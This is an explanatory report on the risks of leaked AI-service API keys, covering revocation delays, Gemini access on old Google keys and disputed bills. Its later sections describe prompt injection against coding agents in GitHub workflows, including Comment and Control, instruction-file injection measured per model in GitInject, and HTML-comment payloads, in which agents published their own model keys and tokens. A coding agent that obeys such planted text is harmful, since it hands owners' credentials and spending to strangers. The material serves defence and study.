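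Rewriting a repository's history would not remove a leaked key from copies elsewhere. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports 8,482 AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. All the keys worked when the company's scanners first found them. Most of the datasets were snapshots of public code repackaged for training AI models, so a key published once could end up in thousands of downloads.

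Many owners still remove a leaked key without revoking it. Demir and colleagues examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. They emailed the owners, advising them to remove and revoke the keys, then checked the sites and keys daily. After two weeks, the number of exposures had fallen by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. The two starting figures differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks.

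Removal was also less permanent than revocation. When the researchers checked again on day 172, exposures had risen to 1,019, while the number of working keys had fallen further, to 660. They think owners had accidentally exposed the same keys again. This can easily happen when an automated build creates the public files, because the next build can put the key back.

### How long leaked keys keep working

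The available measurements suggest that leaked keys often keep working for 48 months. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested a set of secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. At that pace, the rest would take about another decade to stop working.

Truffle Security, which sells similar tools, has followed newer leaks. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon tracked 10,000 working secrets that appeared in public GitHub repositories in September and October 2023. After 31 days, 74% still worked. Most revocations came in the first three days, which suggests that owners either react quickly or not at all. The data cover only a month, so they don't show that the remaining keys were never revoked, as the title claims.

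Both companies benefit from alarming figures. Both also started with secrets that worked when tested, so they would have missed keys that a provider had disabled within seconds. The figures therefore probably overstate how long an average leaked key lasts. They also cover many kinds of secret, so neither is a survival rate for model keys.

In the website study, Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, but only 181 worked. They attribute the failures mainly to keys that had already been revoked or rotated. Working keys of all types, however, had been exposed for an average of 12 months and a maximum of 60. Because the study is academic and has no scanning product behind it, it is useful support for the companies' broader claim that many keys stay exposed for a long time.

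Older keys can also stay valid because nobody uses the accounts any more. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked. Half of the working keys whose age it could determine were more than five years old. Among the accounts whose costs the researchers could see, median spending in July was three cents. The company published these figures when it launched a product that analyses AWS keys. The low spending suggests that many owners had forgotten the accounts, but a thief could still run up a large bill on them.

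A worst-case bound does not depend on any of these percentages, since it has to cover a key that is never revoked. The percentages are more useful for deciding how much effort to put into automating rotation. Leaks are also increasing. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public GitHub commits in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

### Is rotation too slow?

Thieves often find leaked keys within minutes, so even daily rotation can seem pointless. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes an experiment in which the security vendor Clutch Security deliberately leaked AWS keys on a range of sites. Attackers used the keys from GitHub and Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, within minutes. They took several hours to use keys from the text-sharing site Pastebin, and one to five days to use those from GitLab, Reddit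 and Stack Overflow. Clutch concluded that traditional rotation "solves nothing" and recommended short-lived identities and automatic revocation instead.

Other tests support the claim about speed. Meli and colleagues repeatedly uploaded a known string to GitHub and timed how long it took to appear in the site's search results. The median was 20 seconds, and the times ranged from half a second to more than four minutes. The tests measured how soon a thief could find a key, but the thief may not use it until later.

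Entro, another security vendor, planted working AWS keys to study how intruders get access to AI models. According to Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, some of the keys gave access to models hosted by AWS. Cyber Security News reports that the first calls came 9 to 17 minutes after exposure and that some intruders then checked which models they could use. An account on longform.social gives a range of 30 to 105 seconds for six cases in May 2026 where AWS keys were exposed on servers running AI software, but it has no clear author, so its figures deserve less weight. All these tests used AWS keys, so they provide only indirect evidence about keys from Anthropic or OpenAI.

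Some people who try leaked keys are not thieves. In a similar test by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks on the internet, attempts to use AWS keys from GitHub began within minutes, but almost all of them came from a single company. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a consultant who tried exposed US government keys to see whether they still worked and what they could access. The time to first use therefore probably understates how long an owner has before a theft, but a worst-case bound should still assume that the thief starts immediately.

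Clutch is right that rotating keys monthly or even daily will rarely prevent the first loss. In the example, a thief can spend $195 in less than 12 minutes, faster than any ordinary rotation schedule. But of the $10,300 that the thief could spend over 48 months, $10,105 comes after the first month. Rotation prevents that later spending, even if nobody discovers the leak.

Rotation also helps against thieves who find a key long after it leaked. If someone extracts keys from an old dataset next year, any that have been rotated will no longer work. On the sites where Clutch's keys went unused for days, daily rotation would have disabled some of them before anyone tried them.

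### The delay between revocation and refusal

When a key is revoked, the change takes time to reach all of the provider's servers. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, published by the security company Aikido, measured this delay for Google. In each of 10 trials, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

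| Credential | Time from deletion to last accepted request |
|---|---|
| Standard Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 |
| Newer type of Gemini key | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key (earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae) | About 4 seconds |

The standard keys in these trials gave access to Gemini, so they count as model keys. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security problem, but on 22 May 2026 it reopened the report as a highest-priority bug. Leon advises owners to assume that a deleted key works for another 30 minutes. That estimate includes a margin but isn't a guaranteed maximum, because an attacker might be able to extend the 23 minutes by sending requests faster than the researchers did.

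In the example, the delay matters because the thief can reach the monthly bound in under 12 minutes. With a 23-minute delay, the bound for the first month would stay at $195 even if the owner deleted the key the moment it leaked. With a one-minute delay, an owner who deleted the key after five minutes would lose at most $101. Deleting a key quickly can therefore lower the bound on the first month's loss for one type of key but not for another type from the same company.

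The delay also makes it hard to confirm that a key has stopped working. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In the second trial, a single test request would probably have failed and falsely reassured the owner. The last step of the replacement procedure therefore calls for repeated requests over several minutes. Leon did not test keys from OpenAI or Anthropic, but their customers can use the same method with a key created for the purpose.

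A delay of a few seconds before a deleted key stops working can be enough for some attacks. Agavriloae showed that a deleted AWS key could create new credentials before AWS stopped accepting it. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that an intruder with the right permissions could also detect and reverse the owner's changes during such a delay. Google lets customers restore deleted keys, so the owner should also check who has permission to do that.

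### Charges that appear late

Charges can keep rising after an owner deletes a key, even if no one is still using it, because the provider may be slow to record requests that ran before the deletion. This happened to the developer in the previous section who revoked a key within minutes of an alert and then found charges of $15,400.

The charges can also be wrong. PPC Land (2026) reports that in August 2025, a developer who had used Gemini only to translate text found over $1,000 in charges for generating images. After the developer deleted every API key, the total rose by another $200 within 20 minutes. Google later acknowledged a billing error that affected some customers and promised refunds. Some developers said that Google's billing dashboard took up to 48 hours to show accurate usage.

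A rise of $200 within 20 minutes of deletion would also fit Leon's measurements of real use, so the owner cannot answer the question from the bill alone. The owner also needs to know when the requests ran and which key they used. If the provider accepted requests with the deleted key after its deletion, someone was using the key before the deletion took effect. If all the requests came before the deletion, the loss had already happened and the charges only appeared later. Charges that match no requests suggest a billing error.

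Leon recommends watching the graph of requests for each credential in Google's console after deleting a key. But Google groups the rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label. Those requests may come from a thief or from an old program that the owner forgot to update.

### Automatic revocation

Because people rarely react within minutes, GitHub and many providers have automated part of the response. GitHub's secret scanning searches public repositories for strings that match particular providers' key formats. When it finds one, it alerts the provider, which checks whether the key is genuine and decides what to do. GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* lists several other places the scanner also searches, including public JavaScript packages and comments on issues and pull requests.

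OpenAI joined the programme in 2021. According to GitHub (2021), OpenAI automatically disables the keys that GitHub reports, which takes "just a few seconds". Anthropic joined in 2024 and also revokes the keys and notifies their owners (GitHub, 2024). If these systems work as described, they can prevent many thefts, since Entro's planted keys went unused for at least nine minutes.

Other providers respond less strictly. Resend, an email service that recently joined, may revoke a key or only notify its administrators, according to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026). Unkey manages API keys for other companies. Its *GitHub Secret Scanning* says it emails the owner but leaves the key working to avoid interrupting live services. That may suit a customer whose business depends on the key, but it leaves the exposure window open until someone reads the email.

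When AWS detects a leaked key, it restricts the key's permissions instead of disabling it. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that the restricted keys can still do considerable damage. In Truffle Security's sample, 929 of 7,590 working keys for individual AWS users carried this restriction, 112 of them for at least three years. AWS had detected all 929 leaks, but nobody had disabled the keys.

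An owner should use secret scanning but cannot count it towards a worst-case bound, because it covers only certain places and formats. A thief who copies a key from a private computer never has to publish it. Someone who publishes a key can disguise it, and one website owner told Demir and colleagues that the owner's team had scrambled its keys to keep scanners from flagging them. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the leaks it tracked began entirely outside code repositories, such as in the workplace chat service Slack.

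### When the new key leaks too

A new key is no safer than the old one if it can leak in the same way. Clutch tested this by rotating keys every hour and leaking each replacement. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, attackers compromised the replacements at the same rate. Clutch presents this as a failure of rotation, but the result depends on the researchers leaking every new key, so it is weak evidence about what happens when an owner closes the leak before creating a replacement.

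Closing the leak can take some investigation. Eight of the website owners who replied to Demir and colleagues blamed the program that bundles a site's code for visitors' browsers. In one case, a plugin copied all of a project's private settings into the public files, including keys that the browser code never used. If the owner replaced the key and changed nothing else, the next build would publish the new one. Another owner had copied the fault into a new platform along with the old code.

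If every replacement key leaks, exposure is continuous and the thief can keep spending every month. The formula still applies, but *n* counts the months until the owner closes the leak, however often the key changes. The replacements should stay in one workspace. If each new key had its own workspace and its own $50 cap, hourly rotation would let the thief spend up to another $50 every hour.

In the example repository, a stranger who takes control of the agent could steal the new key the same way as the old one. The owner has to move the key out of the agent's reach, or stop strangers from starting the agent, before adding a new key.

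## What can a leaked key do besides spend money?

A spend cap doesn't limit what a key can do for free. Reading a stored document or creating a second key may add nothing to the bill, in which case a $50 cap protects the owner no better than a $50,000 cap.

### Reading stored data

AI providers often store customers' material, such as uploaded documents and long texts reused across requests. Google tells customers to treat a Gemini API key like a password, because someone who obtains it can run up charges and "access private resources". Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* names uploaded files and cached text as the material at risk. Even if the thief has to ask a model about a document instead of downloading it, one cheap request may be enough to reveal its contents.

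In the worst case, a leaked key exposes all the data it can reach, including data that other programs put there. In Anthropic's service, a key can use files that other keys in the same workspace uploaded. A key used only to review public code could therefore expose customer records if a support tool uploaded them to the same workspace. Deleting files after use and keeping unrelated work in separate workspaces both reduce the amount of data a leaked key can expose.

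Revoking a key limits data theft less than it limits spending. It stops further reading, but the thief keeps whatever he has already copied. The owner may also never learn of the theft, because it doesn't produce a large bill.

### Managing keys and limits

The dollar bounds hold only if the stolen key cannot create other keys or raise its own limits. Providers normally withhold these powers from ordinary model keys. OpenAI and Anthropic issue separate administrator keys for managing members, other keys, and projects or workspaces. An OpenAI administrator key cannot send requests to a model, but it can create a service account (an identity for a program), which comes with a working model key.

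Google grants administrative permissions through roles. Changing a key's restrictions, for example, requires a role such as Editor or API Keys Admin. A standard Google key identifies the project to bill but not the caller, so it should not be able to use a permission granted to a particular person or program. A leaked credential for a program with the Editor role is far more dangerous, because a thief could use it to turn on Gemini in a project that had never used it and then create a key.

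### How map keys became Gemini keys

An owner can check all of this when a key is issued, but the answers may be wrong a year later. Google customers discovered this with keys they had published on Google's advice.

For more than a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys were not secrets. It instructed developers using Google Maps to paste a key into a web page's code, where any visitor could read it, and gave similar advice for Firebase, its platform of ready-made services for apps. Publishing the keys was reasonable because they identified a project for billing and did not protect private data.

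Suppose a developer published a Google API key in 2022 to show a map on a website, and in 2025 a colleague enables Gemini in the same Google Cloud project to try out an idea. According to Firebase's documentation, a Google key works for every service enabled in its project unless someone has restricted it. Anyone who copied the key from the website could now send paid requests to Gemini and reach the project's stored files. The key gained this access without either developer changing it and without a warning from Google.

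Leon, then writing for Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys that opened Gemini in this way. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One key had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. The researchers tested that key by requesting a list of available models, which exposed no one's files. Google's servers returned the list, which proved that the key worked.

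In a second, larger count, the mobile security company Quokka found over 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). The count includes every Google key found, whether or not it opened Gemini, so it doesn't show how many did.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. In early December, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reversed its position and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. In January 2026 it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation. When the research came out in February, a Google spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company had measures to detect and block leaked keys when someone tried to use them with Gemini.

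### The €54,000 Firebase case

Despite those measures, customers reported several large losses in the following months. In spring 2026, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post by zanbezi on Google's developer forum, described a Firebase project that was more than a year old. The team had used the project only to let people sign in. They then enabled Firebase AI Logic, a service that connects apps to Gemini, to add a small feature that generated a web snippet from a text prompt. The project's browser key had no restrictions.

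Soon afterwards, automated requests unlike those of the team's real users began to arrive overnight. The team had set a budget alert at €80 and a second alert for unusual costs, but both came a few hours late. By the time anyone reacted, the recorded charges were around €28,000, and the final total was more than €54,000 once delayed costs appeared. The requests stopped after the team disabled the service and replaced its credentials. The loss averages about €69 a minute over 13 hours. At that rate, spending would pass €80 in just over a minute.

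Google's support staff refused to adjust the bill, saying the charges were valid because the requests came from the customer's project. Logan Kilpatrick of Google then replied on the forum. He pointed to the new spend caps, said Google was moving to stop unrestricted keys from working with Gemini, and offered to look into the case. The customer emailed him the details and two weeks later posted on the forum again, still asking for guidance.

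In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*, a South Korean startup says attackers used an Android key that Firebase had created for it in 2016. Requests peaked at 931 a second. The company had never built Gemini into its app, but Gemini must have been enabled in the project, because the company disabled it afterwards. Google's support staff acknowledged that the project might have been compromised but declined to reduce the bill. In late May the company was waiting for the result of a further review. Some details are shaky, since the start and end times in the post are about 30 hours apart, not the 19 in its title. This is one customer's account, but others describe the same pattern.

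The startup could not delete the key immediately, because its live app depended on the key and customers first had to install an update. Limits inside an app don't help either, because a thief can use the key without the app. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post about a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil, the victim points out that the thief copied a Maps key and sent requests straight to Google. Rules about which websites may use a key offer little more protection, because a program can give a false web address.

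### What Google changed

According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google began blocking long-unused, unrestricted keys from Gemini on 7 May 2026 and extended the block to all unrestricted keys on 19 June. Google is also replacing standard keys with auth keys, a new type tied to a service account.

| Type of Google key | What it can reach | Treatment by Gemini |
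|---|---|---|
| Standard, unrestricted | Any service enabled in the project that accepts such keys | Rejected since 19 June 2026 |
| Standard, restricted | The services on its list | Accepted if Gemini is on the list, until a cut-off planned for September 2026 |
| Auth key | Gemini only, by default | Accepted |

The restricted keys matter because of a clean-up in May 2024, when Firebase restricted the old keys it had created automatically. To avoid breaking anything, it allowed each key to use Firebase's services and any others the project had enabled at the time. If those included Gemini, a public key would have ended up with explicit permission to use it, and the June 2026 block would not have applied. Rejecting all standard keys closes this gap.

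Public Firebase keys can still reach Gemini indirectly, through Firebase AI Logic. Firebase's App Check tests whether a request comes from a genuine copy of the app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase will make this check compulsory on 2 November 2026, though owners can delay it until 21 January 2027.

The old keys were risky because their authority depended on the state of the whole project. Anyone who could enable a service could change what a published key could access, probably without knowing that the key existed. A key with a fixed list of permitted services gains a new one only when someone edits the list, but its authority can still grow if people store more data in a service it can already access. An owner who relies on a bound should therefore recheck it whenever someone enables a service, widens a role or starts storing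 a new kind of data.

### Resale and misuse in the victim's name

A thief who has no use for a model can sell access to it. He puts the stolen key in a program that forwards buyers' requests to the provider, and charges the buyers less than the provider would. The buyers never see the key, and its owner is billed for their usage. If the owner revokes the key, the thief can switch to another stolen one.

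In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit alleging that a group had stolen its customers' API keys, used them to get into its AI services and resold the access, along with instructions for making harmful content. It is hard to tell whether a particular bill came from resale. The South Korean startup's attackers sent requests through five cloud regions and, according to the startup's cost records, only generated images. Either a resale business with many buyers or one person running many machines could have produced that pattern.

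Resale does not raise the dollar bound, because the buyers share the same cap. It makes the requests less predictable, since strangers with different aims are using the victim's account. The cap limits how much text they can generate but not its content. At Opus 5.5's standard price, $195 buys 9.75 million output tokens, enough for 19,500 fraudulent emails of 500 tokens each, ignoring the cost of the prompts.

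All these requests appear to the provider to come from the key's owner. Google's support staff attributed the usage billed in the Firebase case to the owner for this reason. A provider could also hold the owner responsible for requests that break its rules and suspend the owner's account, at least until the owner can show that the key was stolen. None of the customers mentioned here reports being blamed for a thief's content, so this risk is an inference from how keys work.

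There is better evidence that a theft can trigger restrictions. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported*, a customer received an email from Google about suspicious activity in the project. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges via Firebase API key*, another victim's log records that Google's abuse system reinstated the project, which implies that it had suspended it earlier. This victim dates the charges to around three days after that entry, so the order of events is unclear.

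In *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a third customer says that Google flagged his account after a key leaked and that he could no longer create projects, just as he was about to start testing an app with users. He also complains that he could only get keys in a new format, but this was probably not a penalty, because Google was moving all its customers to auth keys.

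For a small business, a suspension could cost more than the stolen usage. If it covers the whole account, it also stops products that never used the leaked key. The owner can prepare by keeping records that separate legitimate requests from the rest and by learning how to reach the provider's abuse team.

### Credentials that cost nothing to use

Model keys are unusual because the owner is billed for most of what a thief wants from them. Many other credentials used in software development carry no usage charges. A token with write access to a repository lets its holder change the project's code. A package-publishing token lets its holder release a new version of a software component that other projects download, often automatically. Neither action adds to the owner's bill, so it can't be stopped by a spend cap or trigger a spend alert.

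The harm from a leaked publishing token depends on how many people install the package. If a package has 10,000 installations a day, spread evenly, and a thief's version stays available for one hour, about 417 machines will install it. Further harm depends on what those machines hold, and some may hold more keys. The package's owner cannot calculate a total in dollars because most of the losses fall on strangers.

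Quickly revoking a stolen model key limits what the thief can spend, but revoking a stolen publishing token does not withdraw a harmful version that the thief has already uploaded, and one upload is enough. The useful limits on a publishing token therefore apply before publication, such as requiring a second person to approve each release on a separate device. Ranking credentials by the largest bill each could cause would put this token at the bottom of the list, when it probably belongs near the top.

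### When money is the main loss

A leaked model key is mainly a financial problem if it gives access to only one service, belongs to a project or workspace used for nothing else, cannot reach private data, has no administrative rights, and cannot change its own cap. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* recommends the first two conditions for any new key, advising customers to create it in a stand-alone project and to restrict the services and programs that can use it.

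The key in the example repository was set up for one purpose and has its own cap. Suppose also that it is the only key in its workspace and that the owner stores no private files there.

| Condition | In the example repository | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| One service | The key only sends model requests | Someone enables another service that accepts the key |
| One project or workspace | Only the review agent uses the workspace | A second program moves in |
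| No private data | The agent sends only public code | The owner starts using the same workspace for private code |
| No administrative rights | The key cannot create or change keys | The owner replaces it with an administrator key for convenience |
| A cap the key cannot change | Billing settings need separate permission | The provider or owner lets the key manage billing |

The key meets all five conditions, so the $195 bound covers the main loss in the month of the leak. Someone could still misuse the key in the owner's name, within what $195 can buy, and the provider could suspend the account. If the owner also uses that account for a business, the suspension may do more harm than the misuse.

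The result applies only to the model key. An administrator key in a forgotten settings file on the same runner would let a thief undo the model key's separation without any change to the key itself.

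## How does a stranger's text take control of a coding agent?

A stranger can use someone else's key or token without stealing it by putting a prompt injection where the owner's agent will read it. On GitHub, the injection can go in a pull request or an issue (a public report or request), either of which anyone with an account can open in most public projects.

### One run from start to finish

A review in the example repository goes through five stages.

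1. A stranger opens a pull request from his fork. He chooses the title and description, the name of the branch, the message attached to each change, and the contents of every changed file.
2. GitHub starts the workflow, which receives the model key and a token that can write comments. A standard step copies the code onto the runner. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, the copy included the stranger's changes.
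3. The agent program starts. It loads the project's instruction file, if it finds one, and then the owner's description of the task. Many workflows paste the pull request's title and description into that task.
4. The model asks for a tool, such as a command that reads a file. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model works from. The model may then ask for another tool.
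5. The workflow posts the model's final answer as a comment. Some workflows pass the answer to a script instead.

| Stage | Untrusted text that enters | Ways out for a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Code reaches the runner | Every file in the proposed version, including instruction files | None yet |
| Agent starts | The instruction file, and the title and description pasted into the task | None yet |
| Tools run | File contents, error messages, web pages | Comments, commits and network requests |
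| Workflow publishes the answer | Nothing new | The comment, the job's log, later scripts |

To steal a secret this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text, can reach the secret and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent in the example repository does all three. Even if the repository's owners block every other way to send information out, the agent still has to post comments to do its job, and anyone can read the comments on a public repository.

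An attacker does not have to reach a secret or send one out to waste the owner's money or get a bad change approved.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, demonstrated the whole attack, from injected text to stolen credentials, on agents from three companies. Guan named it Comment and Control, a play on the command-and-control servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. According to the researchers' post, republished in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), GitHub took the place of such a server. The instructions arrived in ordinary GitHub text and the credentials left the same way, so the attacker needed no equipment of their own.

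VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists the attack route for each of the three agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names the same three.

| Agent | Text that carried the instruction | Where the credentials appeared | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Comment on the pull request | Model key, workflow token |
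| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue text and comments | Comment on the issue | Model key |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Issue description, including a part that GitHub doesn't display | A commit | Workflow token, Copilot tokens and others |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that in the first case, Claude ran commands contained in the title and put their output in its answer, which the workflow then posted publicly. In the Gemini attack, Guan followed an issue's genuine content with a section falsely marked as trusted, and the agent published its own key.

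The Copilot attack used an HTML comment, which GitHub stores but does not display on the page. A maintainer who read the issue in a browser would have seen nothing suspicious, but the agent received the full text.

The Next Web reports that the three companies paid Guan's team bounties but did not publicise the flaws. According to VPN Central, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entry for this kind of failure, so an owner who relied on vulnerability alerts might never have heard of it.

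By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. The pull-request attack threatens only repositories that override this default, as the running example does. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* also points out this limit. The Gemini and Copilot attacks came through issues, which the default doesn't cover.

### How GitInject tests live workflows

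Comment and Control showed that such attacks can work, but its three demonstrations cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. GitInject, which Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and have since revised, can separate the two because it repeats the same attack with different models and points of entry.

For each run, the program creates a new public repository, installs a real workflow and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. It waits for GitHub to finish the job, checks what happened and deletes the repository. If the attack was meant to steal a token, the program searches the repository's public comments for it rather than asking a language model, which the attack text might also influence. Manipulated reviews leave no token to search for, so an AI judge assessed those and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

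The tests covered eleven named attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of a coding agent that can run on other companies' models. Some attacks have variants and not every attack suits every workflow, so there were 23 combinations to test. Fifteen of these succeeded against at least one model, including five of the ten attempts to steal credentials. In another successful attack, a stranger's issue led the Cline agent to publish a list of the owner's private repositories. Each test ran five times, and on GitHub all five runs always gave the same result.

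### Why agents trusted a stranger's instruction file

Most of the successful thefts came through instruction files, which coding agents look for by name in a project's folder. Anthropic's agent looks for CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's for AGENTS.md and Google's for GEMINI.md. Maintainers use these files to explain how to test the code or which conventions to follow. The agent program presents the file to the model as guidance from the project's owner, with more authority than the text of a pull request.

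The coding agent finds its instruction file by name and location and doesn't check who wrote it. When the workflow copies a pull request onto the runner, an instruction file in that pull request lands where the owner's file would be, and the agent loads it before starting the review. In this attack, called config-file injection, a stranger can instruct the agent through the pull request it is reviewing, even though no maintainer has accepted the file.

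Anthropic's ready-made step went further and told the model to "always read and follow" the file. This wording makes sense for project guidance, because an agent that could ignore that guidance would be much less useful. The mistake was to apply the same instruction to a file that the project had not yet accepted.

Where an instruction appears can determine whether a coding agent follows it. Google's agent program hides its model key from the commands that the agent runs, but a command can still recover the key from the program itself. Isbarov and colleagues put an instruction to recover the key in a pull request's description, then put the same instruction in an instruction file. All three Gemini models they tested ignored it in the description in every run, but followed it from the instruction file in every run and published the key.

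The results for all nine models show the same gap. The table counts attacks that succeeded out of those tried.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
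| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction files. Both were the newest models tested from their companies, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both files. The researchers decline to conclude from two such attacks per model that the problem is disappearing.

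The table leaves out denial of wallet, an attack that doesn't depend on tricking the model. It succeeded even against Opus 4.7, through an ordinary pull request description.

The exact wording mattered little in these tests. The researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten ways each, then tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version succeeded through the instruction file, and every version failed through the pull request text, though each version ran only once.

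The surrounding software could determine whether an attack succeeded. With Claude's agent on GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face, both instruction-file attacks succeeded in all five runs on every platform. An instruction in the pull request text to steal a token failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face agent gave the pull request text the same authority as the instruction file.

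The researchers changed the trigger of Google's workflow so that it could receive secrets for a fork's pull request. They left the Claude and OpenAI reviewers on the ordinary trigger, which supplies no model key for a public fork. The results therefore apply most directly to projects that supply the key in some other way, as the example repository does.

### Why simulations missed these attacks

Running real workflows is slow, so most researchers test agents in simulators, which imitate the tools and return invented results. AgentDojo classed 10 of 14 working attack channels as safe, mainly because it lacked a real runner's files. A command that finds the saved workflow token on a real runner returns nothing in the simulator, because the imitation folder doesn't contain one. The simulator then records a failed attack even though the model did what the attacker wanted.

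AgentDojo also made the opposite mistake eight times, predicting success for attacks that a real runner blocks. Some agents run commands in a restricted environment that removes the token or blocks connections to outside computers, but the simulator had no such restrictions.

Neither problem shows up in overall accuracy. Of the 69 attack channels compared, 55 failed in reality. Two other simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that all 69 would fail. They missed all 14 that succeeded but were still right 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo. A simulator with realistic files and restrictions could do better.

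Isbarov and colleagues also describe an attack that only a live test could rule out. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest weaknesses, and it proposed an attack on a workflow that repairs failing tests. The error message of a failing test would contain an instruction for the agent to attach an official release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account because it first looked up the related pull request in a list that GitHub leaves empty for forks.

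The rule that protects the owner of such a workflow probably had nothing to do with AI. It can count towards a worst-case bound because GitHub enforces it outside the model, but a small edit to the workflow's trigger could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

### How many public workflows are exposed?

The live tests used a handful of workflows. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories to estimate how common the weakness is. Every workflow used an AI agent or a simpler step that sends text to a model.

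Their program reads a workflow's definition without running the workflow. It marks all text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's description, and tracks where that text goes in the workflow, a method called taint analysis. The program reports a problem if the text reaches an agent that can use tools, or a model whose answer a later script uses to change something.

A workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository had both problems. When someone opened an issue, the workflow pasted the issue's title and description into a prompt asking a model for suitable labels, and a script then applied the labels the model chose. A setting let any GitHub user trigger the workflow. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.

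The program found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text reached a sensitive point. In 362 of them, an effective check, such as a list of permitted users, stopped strangers from starting the agent. The researchers did not count instructions telling the model to ignore injections as checks, for the same reason they cannot count towards a bound. They reviewed the remaining 519 workflows by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of all workflows examined.

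The outsider's text came from an issue's title or description in 429 of the 496 cases, and from a pull request's in only 50. In the example repository the danger comes from pull requests, so it is a less common kind of exposed project.

It is also unusual in having a true agent. In 393 cases the workflow used a step called ai-inference, which sends text to a model and returns the answer, without giving the model any tools. The danger arose when a script later treated the answer as safe. An owner listing an AI system's authority should therefore include everything later scripts will do with its output.

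The count of 496 may include workflows that can't be attacked in practice. Wang and colleagues read the workflows but did not attack them, and a missing secret or a broken setting might stop some of the attacks. Of the first 343 cases they found, they gave priority to 187 in repositories that had at least one star (GitHub's form of bookmark) or a record of a successful run. The other 156 had neither, so many of those workflows may not be in use.

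The program probably also missed some cases. When the researchers checked 400 warnings that only rival tools had produced, they found 13 real vulnerabilities. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the reported cases by the time the study appeared. Another 153 were already publicly known but had not been fixed.

### Attacks found in the wild

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real prompt injection attempts in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments written between August 2025 and September 2026. They searched for HTML comments like the one in the Copilot attack, used two AI models to pick out those that seemed to address an AI system, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

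They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to make the agent do work for the attacker, and 8 to dictate the agent's verdict on an issue or a change.

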